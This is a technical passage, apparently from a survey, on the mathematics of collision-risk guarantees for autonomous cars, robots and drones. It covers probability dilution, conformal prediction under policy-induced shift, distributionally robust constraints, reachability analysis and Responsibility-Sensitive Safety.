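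Satellite operators have known about this effect since the early 2000s. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that it occurs because the collision region is bounded. When the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of two satellites, the computed probability of a safe pass is always at least 99.5%, even if they are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

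A lower threshold helps only up to a certain ratio. A NASA team treated any computed probability above 0.044% as high risk. This threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions at a ratio of 10 and 65% at a ratio of 20. Above a ratio of about 34, it catches none, because the computed probability can't reach 0.044%.

Balch and colleagues prove that any method that describes an unknown fixed quantity with an ordinary probability density will almost always assign a high probability to some false statement. They call this *false confidence*. The proof draws a very small region around the true value. The statement "the value lies outside this region" is false, but it receives a high probability because the region is too small to hold much. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also treats dilution as a special case of false confidence.

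The figure of 0.08% would be correct if the other car's position really varied by 50 m from one occasion to the next, because the car would then seldom be inside a particular 2 m circle. Balch and colleagues accept this reasoning for real randomness. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one in a random direction, a stronger push does make a collision less likely. They object to treating poor data in the same way, since worse tracking doesn't move a satellite off a collision course.

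The difference matters even if the computed risk is right on average. If the other car were equally likely to be anywhere beforehand, about eight in 10,000 passes with this prediction would end in a collision. With better data, the planner could identify and avoid those eight, but with a 50 m standard deviation it accepts all 10,000. On real roads, the collision rate would probably be higher, because lanes and junctions bring cars to the same places.

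Dilution also changes the routes that planners choose. In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023), a moderate rise in uncertainty made a planner keep farther from obstacles. With very high uncertainty, the planner returned to the straight path between start and goal because a detour no longer lowered the estimated collision probability.

The planner that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues use to test their predictors has a constraint of this kind. It estimates the risk as the probability density at the robot's position times the area of the collision circle. For a circle with a 2 m radius and a 5% risk limit, this constraint would permit any position once the standard deviation of the prediction exceeded 6.3 m. A second rule keeps the robot a fixed distance from each pedestrian's predicted position, which prevents it from driving straight at that position.

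### Why half-space margins avoid dilution

Ren and colleagues' planner forbids the whole half-plane on the near side of its tangent line. Because this region has no far edge, more probability enters it as the uncertainty grows, and none leaves on the other side. The table applies both calculations to the 10 m pass.

| Standard deviation | Risk from the 2 m circle | Risk from the half-plane |
|---|---|---|
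| 2 m | 0.0013% | 0.0032% |
| 7 m | 1.5% | 13% |
| 50 m | 0.08% | 44% |

When the predicted position is on the safe side of the line, greater uncertainty always raises the half-plane risk, which approaches 50% as uncertainty grows. With a 5% limit, the required distance is 2 m plus 1.645 standard deviations, which is 13.5 m when the standard deviation is 7 m and 84 m when it is 50 m.

The method also works with learned predictors. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), a network outputs a mixture of Gaussians for each person's position, for instance one Gaussian for turning left and another for going straight. The planner draws a separate half-plane for each Gaussian, facing its mean. The collision circle lies inside every half-plane, so the weighted sum of the half-plane risks is an upper bound on the collision probability.

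Half-planes can still miss collisions when the data are poor. Suppose two cars are on course for a head-on collision, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 50 m. That error alone will put the predicted miss distance above 84 m in 24% of cases, and the planner will then accept the pass. For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend a stricter test, manoeuvring whenever the uncertainty region overlaps the collision region. With a 95% region, this test misses at most 5% of impending collisions, however poor the data. In the example, it requires a predicted miss distance of 19 m when the standard deviation is 7 m, and 124 m when it is 50 m.

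Distances like these would keep a car from moving in traffic until the planner had better data. Both tests also rely on the reported standard deviation. If the true value is 1.5 times as large, a planned half-plane risk of 5% is again 14%, unless the designer requires the constraint to hold for a whole set of possible probability distributions.

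## When the policy changes how others behave

*Conformal prediction* sizes a safety margin without using a reported standard deviation. It relies on errors that a predictor has already made on data from outside its training set. For the gap between two cars with ε = 0.05, the procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the predictor to 99 recorded situations.
2. Give each situation a *score*, here the number of metres by which the actual gap fell short of the predicted one.
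3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, q.
4. Require every new predicted gap to be at least 3 m + q.

The new situation also has a score, making 100 in all. Suppose the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the actual gap is at least 3 m. With N recorded scores, the planner takes the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable.

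This argument doesn't require the errors to be Gaussian. If they are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, q approaches 1.645 m as the data grow, and the planner arrives at the same 4.645 m as before. If the errors have a different distribution, q adjusts to it. The argument also doesn't depend on how the predictor or the policy works, so both can be neural networks.

To cover a whole manoeuvre, the planner scores each prediction by the largest distance between predicted and actual position at any step. The region is then a tube of radius q around the predicted path that contains the other car's entire path with probability 95%. If the planned path stays at least 3 m + q from the predicted one at every step, the joint constraint holds, and the designer doesn't have to divide ε among the steps.

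The 95% is an average over both situations and recorded samples. If one driver in 25 is aggressive, the tube may miss every aggressive driver and still meet its target. The risk also varies between samples, and about one set of 99 scores in ten gives a margin with a true risk of 8% or more. A designer who wants a guarantee for the sample in hand has to accept a confidence error δ and set the margin at a higher-ranked score. With 1,000 scores, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one standard formula gives the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

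### Data from the old policy

Exchangeability fails when the car's own policy changes how other people move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings don't show what the pedestrian would do if the car accelerated. Such a *policy-induced shift* in behavior makes the calibration circular, because the margin determines the car's path, the path affects the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's reaction determines how large the margin should have been.

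Mahrous and Di Pietro show in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) that the total variation bound for a wrong model also covers this shift. However, the distance between the old and new distributions can be close to 1.

Recalibrating after each change doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a pedestrian steps further aside the closer a car passes, so that the tube needs a radius of 1.5 m minus half the radius the planner is using. The planner starts with a cautious 2 m, and recalibration shows that 0.5 m would have been enough. It switches to 0.5 m and drives closer, and now the tube needs 1.25 m. The radius eventually settles at 1 m, but until then every second policy uses a tube that is too small.

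### Enlarging the tube before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the radius before they deploy the new policy. They assume a known bound β on how strongly others react: if the car's controls change by at most some amount at every step, nobody else's path moves by more than β times that amount. The prediction errors can't grow by more than that either. A radius r for the new policy is therefore large enough if

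r ≥ q + β × (largest change in the controls)

where q comes from runs under the old policy. The new controls depend on r, so r appears on both sides. The planner can search for the smallest r that works, solving its planning problem again for each candidate. Alternatively, it can use a second bound, on how much its own controls change per metre of radius. The product of the two bounds is the *gain* κ, and if κ is below 1, the smallest safe radius has a simple formula:

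- (q + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ), if q is no larger than the old radius
- (q − κ × old radius) / (1 − κ), if q is larger

The planner deploys the new policy, collects new runs, and repeats the calculation. The table continues the example with κ = 0.8, a cautious bound because the true effect is 0.5.

| Episode | Recalibration only: radius used | Radius needed | With the correction: radius used | Radius needed |
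|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 1.25 m | 1.17 m | 0.92 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 0.88 m | 1.03 m | 0.99 m |
| 4 | 0.88 m | 1.06 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

With the correction, the radius is never too small.

The guarantee holds for each new policy with confidence 1 − δ, provided that the planner finds a feasible path and the first policy meets the limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough for any policy the car might use. In a dense crowd, a radius that large could leave no feasible path, which is the frozen robot problem.

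The guarantee for each update has its own chance of failing, so for 95% confidence that all 20 hold, the designer again divides δ = 0.05 by 20. This raises the rank from the 939th of 1,000 scores to the 955th.

### A car and a pedestrian

In the main simulated test, a car drives past a pedestrian for 5 seconds and has to stay at least 0.8 m away, with ε = 0.1. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and moves away from the car, at up to 1 m/s when the car is very close. The predictor deliberately leaves out this reaction. Each episode consists of 1,000 runs.

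With the correction, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled near 0.78 m. The car's cost fell, and both the tube and the 0.8 m rule met the 90% target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the correction, the share of pedestrians who stayed inside the tube dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Two methods that never updated their first calibration used radii near 0.54 m, and their coverage was also close to zero.

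Coverage fell so far because the prediction errors were similar for all the pedestrians. The random part of their movement has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 m in each direction after 5 seconds, so most of the 0.78 m comes from the reaction that the predictor ignores. A radius 0.24 m too small misses almost everyone. Real pedestrians vary more, so a similar shortfall would probably reduce coverage less.

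In this test, the unpredicted movement is away from the car, so a pedestrian outside the tube is usually farther from the car than predicted. Near-zero coverage therefore mainly shows that the proof has failed, not that collisions are common.

### Six quadcopters

The second test makes the difference between coverage and safety even clearer. One quadcopter flies to a goal among five others with learned policies, again with ε = 0.1. A safety filter adjusts the first quadcopter's own learned policy to keep it out of the others' tubes. With the correction, the tube radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and about 1 m after five, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than with any other method. But all the methods, including those without the correction, were safe in every evaluation run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to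 avoid collisions among themselves, so their behaviour hardly changed when the first quadcopter's policy did. The test therefore shows that the method can remove excess caution, but not that the correction prevents collisions.

This test used a gain of κ = 0.6. The safety guarantee holds for any κ below 1, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. The stricter condition comes from episodes in which the radius has to grow, where the bound on its distance from the final radius is multiplied by 2κ/(1 − κ), or 3 for κ = 0.6. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. A radius that starts far too large and mostly shrinks can therefore settle even with κ above 1/3, as it does in the table above.

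The planner computes a 90% radius for each of the five neighbours and uses the largest. Each neighbour then leaves its tube with probability at most 10%, but by the union bound the probability that at least one does could be as high as 50%. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%. Using the largest error among the five in each run as the score would extend the 90% guarantee to all five neighbours together.

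### Where the bound on reactions comes from

Everything now depends on β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from how much each agent's next position depends on the current positions and controls. When the car affects the pedestrian only through its position, the formula is

β = a × D × (1 + g + g² + … + gᵀ⁻¹)

Here a is how far the pedestrian's next position shifts per metre of change in the car's position, and D is how far a unit change in the controls can move the car over T steps. An existing difference between two pedestrian paths can grow by a factor of g in one step.

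In the pedestrian test, no finite β covers every case, because the push reverses abruptly if the car passes through the pedestrian's exact position. If the two always stay at least 0.8 m apart, a is about 0.076, D is 5 m per m/s, g is about 1.076 and T is 50, which makes β about 190. A change of 1 cm/s in the car's velocity would add 1.9 m to the radius, and to keep κ below 1, the planner could change that velocity by only about 5 mm/s per metre of radius. Yet even a complete change of policy can't move this pedestrian's path by more than 10 m, since the push never exceeds 1 m/s and lasts 5 seconds.

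Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula grows steeply with the horizon and can be overly conservative. As a practical alternative, they propose trying a grid of radii, measuring how much the paths change between them, and using the steepest change as the bound. Under mild assumptions, this bound is valid up to a confidence error that adds to δ. But measuring reactions to a small radius means driving with that radius before anyone has shown that it is safe. The comparison also needs pairs of runs in which only the policy differs, so the same random disturbances must be replayed, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street. β would therefore probably come from a simulator, and the guarantee would again depend on a model of other people, although only on how strongly they react.

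The bound also assumes that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in how others react. In the two-car merge, a small change in one car's approach can change which car goes first, which moves the other car's path by metres. A β large enough to cover that shift would rule out almost any update.

The method has two further limits for a neural network. First, the formula for β assumes that the planner fixes its list of controls at the start of each run. A network that responds to what it sees would change its controls as the pedestrian reacts, and the bound would have to include this feedback. Second, after retraining, the designer would need to bound the largest change in the network's actions and multiply that bound by β.

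Reweighting the old data would avoid the need for β. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to old runs that are more typical of the new policy. These methods require calculating how the change of policy alters each run's probability, which is hard when runs have many dimensions. The paper also assumes a safe first policy. If the old policy always passed pedestrians slowly, no weighting of its runs can show how pedestrians react to a fast pass.

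### Teams that share their design

A bound on reactions is easier to justify when one designer controls all the agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams with several classes of robots, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each class has its own margin, but changing one margin can affect every robot.

Errors within a team are not independent, so a mission with six robots doesn't count as six samples. Cherenson and Panagou therefore compute one score per class for each mission. If every robot has to stay within its margin, the score is the largest error in the class. If the designer tolerates one failure among five robots, the score is the fourth-smallest error. The robots compute these scores, and find the score at the required rank, by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop the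 calculation early, the result can only be too large, which is safe.

The update corrects each class's calibrated value by adding a sensitivity coefficient times the distance between the old and new margins. If no set of margins satisfies all these conditions, the team returns to its first, cautious margins. The coverage guarantee holds after every update, even when robots react to one another during a mission.

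In one simulation, three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones share a load. The score is the largest difference between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. Cherenson and Panagou derived sensitivity coefficients of 0.106 for the light class and 0.324 for the heavy class from the drones' equations, and all the changes they measured in paired simulations were smaller. They ran five rounds of 500 missions each, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Both classes started with a margin of 1.5 newtons, which fell to 0.159 for the light drones but only to 1.481 for the heavy ones. The final margins held in 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, respectively.

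That derivation used the drones' control rules, their communication network and limits on their force errors. Nobody has a comparable model of the driver in the next lane. The margins also apply to force errors, so designers still have to show how those margins relate to what they consider unsafe.

Cherenson and Panagou also use their data more efficiently. They choose the rank from the exact binomial distribution, so for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 they need at least 59 missions, the same number as in a test without failures. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' formula needs at least 600 runs. For a risk of one in ten million, the first method needs about 30 million runs and the second about 150 trillion, and both would need a new set after every update.

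### Repeating until the margins settle

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, don't use a bound on reactions during the updates. Their planner starts with no margin for prediction error. In each round, it collects 250 simulated runs, calibrates a margin for each of ten prediction steps, and moves the old margins most of the way to the new ones. It stops when the margins change very little. The usual conformal guarantee holds only at a fixed point, where the margins produce exactly the behaviour on which they were calibrated. With two agents, 42.5% of runs in the first round had collisions, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

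Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulations of two and three vehicles crossing a circle. Only one vehicle used conformal margins in the two-vehicle runs, while all of them did in the three-vehicle runs. The table lists positions outside the predicted region separately from collisions. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide.

| Vehicles (allowed misses) | Method | Positions outside the region | Collisions | Successful runs |
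|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (15%) | No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two (15%) | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two (15%) | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two (15%) | Repeated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three (10%) | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three (10%) | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three (10%) | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
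| Three (10%) | Repeated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the planner too cautious with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and too optimistic with three. A designer therefore can't assume the shift will be in the safe direction. With three vehicles, the single calibration missed 40.4% of positions against an allowed 10%, but only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision. With two vehicles, the three conformal methods had zero, one and three collisions in 200 runs, too few to rank them.

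The proof of convergence requires the whole loop to be a contraction, meaning that any difference between two distributions of behaviour shrinks with each round. With three vehicles and no retraining of the predictor, the margins met the stopping rule after four rounds but began to swing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. A small change between two rounds therefore does not prove that the loop has reached a stable fixed point.

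No method can remove this kind of condition completely. Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the strength of the feedback by L, the largest change in the data's distribution (in total variation) per unit of change in the deployed predictor. If L is 1 or more, a method with a finite sample can guarantee coverage at the fixed point for every such environment only if it sometimes returns a region that contains all possible outcomes. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which is four times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 0.9.

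Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a system for merging into traffic predicts the probability that drivers yield. In the first environment, drivers always yield slightly more often than the system predicts, and in the second, slightly less often. Data from any single deployment look almost the same in both, but repeated retraining pushes the prediction close to 100% in the first and close to 0% in the second, so a region that is right for one is wrong for the other. This is a worst case, and a particular road may be easier. The result also concerns coverage at the fixed point, whereas Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantee coverage only for the next policy and assume a known bound on reactions.

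### Changes that the car doesn't cause

Other drivers also behave differently in fog or heavy traffic, whatever the car does. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) deal with such shifts by generating new calibration data. They choose a quantity the car can observe, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each of its values. On the road, the car measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors and calibrates on them. Because the generated errors differ somewhat from real ones, the planner adds a margin that covers every distribution within an estimated distance of the generated one. Estimating that distance requires some real data from the new conditions or from similar ones.

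In the simulated test, a car shares a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles whose paths differ across ten environments, and the observed quantity is their average sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues trained the model on five of the environments and tested it on all ten, with ε = 0.1. With the added margin, the predicted regions met the 90% target in every environment and the car was almost always safe. Fixed calibration data led to frequent violations when the car planned only once, at the start, and synthetic data without the margin led to some. When the car replanned at every step, collisions fell even where the regions still missed the target.

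Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning took less than half a second per step, but each simulation step lasts only an eighth of a second. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

### Certifying a trained policy without equations

Conformal prediction can also replace the equations that a certificate needs. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict the next state and another to act. They run the policy inside the learned model, compare the predictions with 1,000 real runs of the same policy, and compute an error radius for each step. They then draw a region of that radius around each predicted state. A starting state passes if none of its regions touches an unsafe state. This check is a form of *reachability analysis*, which works out where a system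 could be after each step.

They then test N fresh starting states and bound the probability of staying safe by

(share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − ε) × (1 − δ)

where ε is the allowed probability that a run leaves its regions. With their settings of N = 2,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound can't exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes. A limit of 5% on the risk of a violation is therefore out of reach without a smaller ε and more data.

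The theorem also assumes that the regions hold with probability 90% from every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction gives 90% only on average over starting states, so the failures could be concentrated in the states that pass. Subtracting the 10% instead of multiplying by 0.9 avoids this assumption. Also keeping δ separate from the risk gives a bound of about 87% when every state passes.

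Ma and colleagues train the policy to make the check easier to pass. They tested this in seven settings, including balancing a pole, following a lane and flying a drone. In the pole task, their policy kept a high guarantee for at least 50 steps, while the policies from five competing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. Two of the competing methods also had good guarantees in the drone task, but only because their drones learned to hover in place.

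This is one of the few guarantees that apply directly to a trained network without requiring a known model of the world, but it holds only for the policy and surroundings that produced the calibration runs. If other drivers later learn that the car always gives way and start cutting in, the error radii no longer apply, even though the network hasn't changed.

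## Protecting against many possible models and against an adversary

A designer who doesn't trust any single probability law can require the risk limit to hold for many laws at once. An *ambiguity set* contains all the laws that the guarantee has to cover, and a *distributionally robust* chance constraint requires

P(unsafe event under policy π and model M) ≤ ε for every M in the set

The total variation bound for a wrong model fits this pattern. If the set contains every distribution within 0.01 of the planner's model in total variation, a planned risk of 4% means a risk of at most 5% under every distribution in the set. If the risk limit is one in ten million, the set's radius can be at most one in ten million, so designers usually describe the plausible distributions in other ways.

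### Every law with the same mean and variance

Suppose a planner has the mean and standard deviation of the gap between two cars, but not the shape of its distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, the safety margin that covers every possible shape is √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations.

| Risk limit ε | Margin for a Gaussian | Margin for every law with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
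| 0.1% | 3.1 | 32 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.2 | 3,162 |

With a standard deviation of 1 m and a 5% limit, the mean gap rises from 4.645 m to 7.36 m. With a limit of one in ten million, it is more than 3 km.

No smaller margin would cover the whole set. At 5%, under the worst distribution, 5% of drivers come 4.36 m closer than average and the other 95% stay 23 cm farther away. This resembles real traffic, where some drivers occasionally swerve. At one in ten million, under the worst distribution, one driver in ten million moves more than 3 km, which no car can do in a few seconds. A designer can exclude such distributions by adding a physical limit on movement to the set.

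Risk allocation also increases the margin much more when the margin must cover every distribution shape. Splitting 5% equally over the 20 steps of the merge raises the Gaussian margin from 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations, but it raises the margin that covers every shape from 4.4 to 20. With a margin of 20 standard deviations, the mean gap would be 23 m.

*Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (Nair, Tseng and Borrelli, 2022) compared three planners, over ten runs each, at a simulated intersection with two other vehicles. The first planner assumed Gaussian noise, the second guarded against every probability distribution with the same mean and variance, and the third guarded against every disturbance within fixed bounds.

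| Result | Gaussian | Every shape | Every bounded disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps with a violated constraint | 3.88% | 3.69% | 1.07% |
| Average time to finish | 8.59 s | 8.73 s | 9.15 s |
| Average closest distance to another vehicle | 0.19 m | 0.36 m | 0.52 m |

Covering every shape of noise distribution raised the margin from 2 to 6.55 standard deviations but hardly reduced violations. The simulated noise was a Gaussian with its tails cut off, so there were few extreme disturbances for the larger margin to guard against. The planner for bounded disturbances should have had no violations, because the noise stayed within its bounds. A likely reason for its 1.07% violation rate is that the software solves an approximation that can allow plans the original constraints forbid. The car also simply brakes when the planner finds no solution.

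Extra margin doesn't always make a maneuver slower. When Nair and colleagues simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic, the planner that covered every shape stayed farther from the other car and finished in 10.3 seconds instead of 11.2, by departing more from its reference path.

The guarantee still requires the correct mean and variance. If the true standard deviation is 2 m instead of 1 m, the 4.36 m margin guarantees only that the risk is at most 17%. A driver who decides not to yield changes the mean, and the set covers that driver only if the designer included such decisions when estimating the mean and variance.

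### Sets built around data

An ambiguity set can also contain every distribution close to a recorded sample. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For instance, moving 5% of the probability by 2 m gives a distance of 0.1 m. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample.

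The paper's main theorem turns this requirement into a calculation on the recorded data. We can imagine an adversary who may change the recorded gaps by an average of at most the radius, and who pushes as many as possible below 3 m, starting with the nearest. If every recorded gap is at least 5 m, a radius of 0.1 m lets the adversary push at most 5% of them below 3 m, because each must shrink by at least 2 m. In general, if every sample lies a distance d from the unsafe region, the worst-case risk is the radius divided by d.

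Suppose the recorded errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. With ε = 0.05, a radius of 1 cm requires a mean gap of 5.15 m, and a radius of 10 cm requires 7.06 m. With a limit of one in ten million, even the 1 cm radius would require a gap of about 100 km. A distance based on squared movements penalizes the imaginary opponent more heavily for long moves, which reduces that gap to roughly 40 m.

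*Data-driven Wasserstein distributionally robust generalized Nash equilibrium problems with heterogeneous uncertainty* (Pantazis, Franci and Grammatico, 2023) sets the radius from the number of samples and a confidence error δ, so that the set contains the true law with probability at least 1 − δ. More data allow a smaller radius, but the rate depends on how many quantities the law describes. Halving the radius takes about four times as much data for a single gap, but can take about a trillion times as much for a path with 40 coordinates. It therefore helps to build the set around one quantity that matters for safety.

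This calculation covers only sampling error. If the car later meets drivers unlike the recorded ones, their distribution can lie outside the set, however large the sample was. Pantazis and colleagues suggest a larger radius for such cases, but a designer can't determine how much larger from the sample size alone.

In the two-car merge, the true distribution can fall outside the set. Suppose the planner uses a radius of 10 cm and a mean gap of 7.06 m, but 10% of drivers follow the opposite equilibrium, which reduces their mean gap to zero. The true distribution is then 0.71 m from the expected one, about seven times the radius, and the risk is about 10% instead of 5%. Protection weakens gradually, because doubling the radius at most doubles the worst-case risk. If the true distance were known to be 0.71 m, the planner could still guarantee a risk below about 35%.

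Solving the exact problem is computationally hard even for linear constraints, so Hota and colleagues instead limit the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average outcome in the worst fraction ε of cases. This condition is stricter than the chance constraint and also accounts for how severe violations are.

### Ambiguity sets among interacting agents

In the game that Pantazis and colleagues study, each agent builds a Wasserstein set from its own private data and minimises its worst-case expected cost over that set. They prove that, with high confidence, each agent's true expected cost at an equilibrium is no higher than this worst-case value. The shared constraints are deterministic, so the guarantee concerns only costs and doesn't limit collision risk. They demonstrate the method on electricity trading and competition between producers.

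*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on distance from the data, which makes an equilibrium easier to compute. It cites Fabiani and Franci (2023), who instead put the ambiguity into the shared chance constraints, which is closer to what a driving game needs.

In these games, the ambiguity concerns random quantities such as demand or noise, while every agent still plays an equilibrium. A very large ambiguity set protects an agent against unusual weather but not against a driver who follows the other equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also cite Lanzetti and colleagues (2025) on an equilibrium concept that protects against uncertainty about opponents' behaviour.

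Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints*, drop the assumption of an equilibrium. They control one agent while others react to it according to known linear equations plus an unknown term that stays within a known set. The controller must meet its chance constraint for every value of that term. The distribution of the agent's own disturbances is unknown, so the controller uses a Wasserstein set of distributions around recorded data. The guarantee has two confidence levels, corresponding to ε and δ.

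This division makes sense for driving, because engineers can take many measurements of a car's own disturbances, whereas other people's choices don't follow a stable law. But the designer must still know how strongly others react and how far they can depart from the equations. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues assume that this information is available and suggest obtaining it with conformal prediction, which adds its own chance of error.

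### Certificates for a range of models

A certificate can also cover many models. In the earlier example, the gap between two cars grew by one car length with probability 0.75 and otherwise shrank by one. If the designer knows only that the probability of growing is at least 0.6, the function V(x) = (2/3)ˣ never rises on average for any probability in that range, so it bounds the collision risk for all of them. To keep the risk below 5%, the cars must then start eight car lengths apart, compared with three when the probability is known to be 0.75.

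This proof even covers a driver who changes the probability at every step in response to the car, because the condition on V concerns one step at a time and holds for every probability in the range.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate the search for certificates over a range of parameters. They treat the unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, which lets them reuse existing methods. Both V and the policy can then depend on the parameter. In the example, V(x) = ((1 − p)/p)ˣ gives an exact bound for each probability p. However, a policy that depends on p is useful only if the car can determine p.

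Mallik and Žikelić's program divides the parameter range into boxes and tries to prove for each box either that a suitable policy exists or that none does. On three versions of a random walk, using the better of two solvers for each version, it proved one or the other for at least 85% of the range in under two and a half minutes. They haven't tried it on driving or on neural policies, and it requires polynomial equations.

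### Reachable sets and bounded disturbances

Worst-case methods don't use probabilities. A *forward reachable set* contains every state an agent could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds. If a car stays out of the other cars' reachable sets, it can't hit them as long as the disturbances stay within those bounds, even if an adversary chooses them.

How cautious worst-case planning makes a car depends mostly on how far ahead the guarantee has to hold. Suppose another driver can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². After one second, that driver's car could be 1.5 m from its predicted position, so the gap must be 4.5 m to satisfy the 3 m rule. After three seconds, it could be 13.5 m away, and the required gap is 16.5 m. Worst-case planning requires little extra space if the car needs protection only until it can brake or back out, but soon becomes impractical for a whole merge.

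In *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis*, Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025) combine reachable sets with a game in which agents repeatedly improve their plans in response to their neighbours. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots, in two and three dimensions. The reachable sets enter the game as penalties in each agent's cost, so an agent could in principle accept some overlap if it saved enough time. The method therefore lacks the safety guarantee that is the strongest argument for planning against the worst case.

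Outland and Arya (2026), in *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons*, keep the bounds as constraints. They surround each agent's planned path with a tube that a feedback controller can keep the agent inside, and they choose the tube's width together with the path. For each shared constraint, the planner adds the largest change that movement within the tubes could cause, including an allowance for curvature. If the constraint still holds, it holds for every admissible disturbance. They test the method on two spacecraft problems, one in which a satellite jams another's radio signal without being detected and one in which a satellite blocks sunlight from another's solar panels.

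The players in these tests have opposing goals, but the theorem covers only disturbances around the planned paths. If a rival chooses a different path altogether, the planner has to detect this and plan again.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another way to reduce the caution is to assume that other drivers behave reasonably, rather than guard against everything their cars can physically do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns ordinary duties of care into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

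For a car following another, the minimum distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula allows the car behind to accelerate at a during its reaction time ρ, and then requires it to brake at b or harder. It assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B. If both cars drive at 30 mph, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 23.6 m. If the car behind commits to braking at 8 m/s² as well, it falls to 9.7 m.

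The best argument for RSS is that it needs no probabilistic model of human behaviour. In the RSS model, no crashes happen if every driver keeps these distances and responds correctly when a distance becomes unsafe. Engineers can also use the rules as a safety filter around a neural network, and investigators can check afterwards who broke them.

However, RSS doesn't give the probability of a crash, because people break rules. A car that follows RSS can still be hit, and under the model someone else is then to blame. This matters in practice because the Waymo car was not the main contributor in most of the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined. The rules can also make a car too cautious. With the first set of numbers, merging between two cars at 30 mph requires a gap of more than 47 m plus the length of the merging car. Human drivers accept much smaller gaps, so the frozen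 robot problem can return.

### Why an adversary is different from noise

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure averaged over possible behaviour. Suppose a driving network fails when another car approaches in one particular way, which happens by chance in one encounter in 100,000. A test of 30,000 random encounters would have a 74% chance of showing no failure. An attacker with a copy of the network could simulate a million approaches, find about ten that cause a crash, and use one of them every time. The risk per encounter is 0.001% in ordinary traffic but close to 100% against this attacker. Both figures are correct because they describe the same policy under different probability distributions for the other driver's behaviour.

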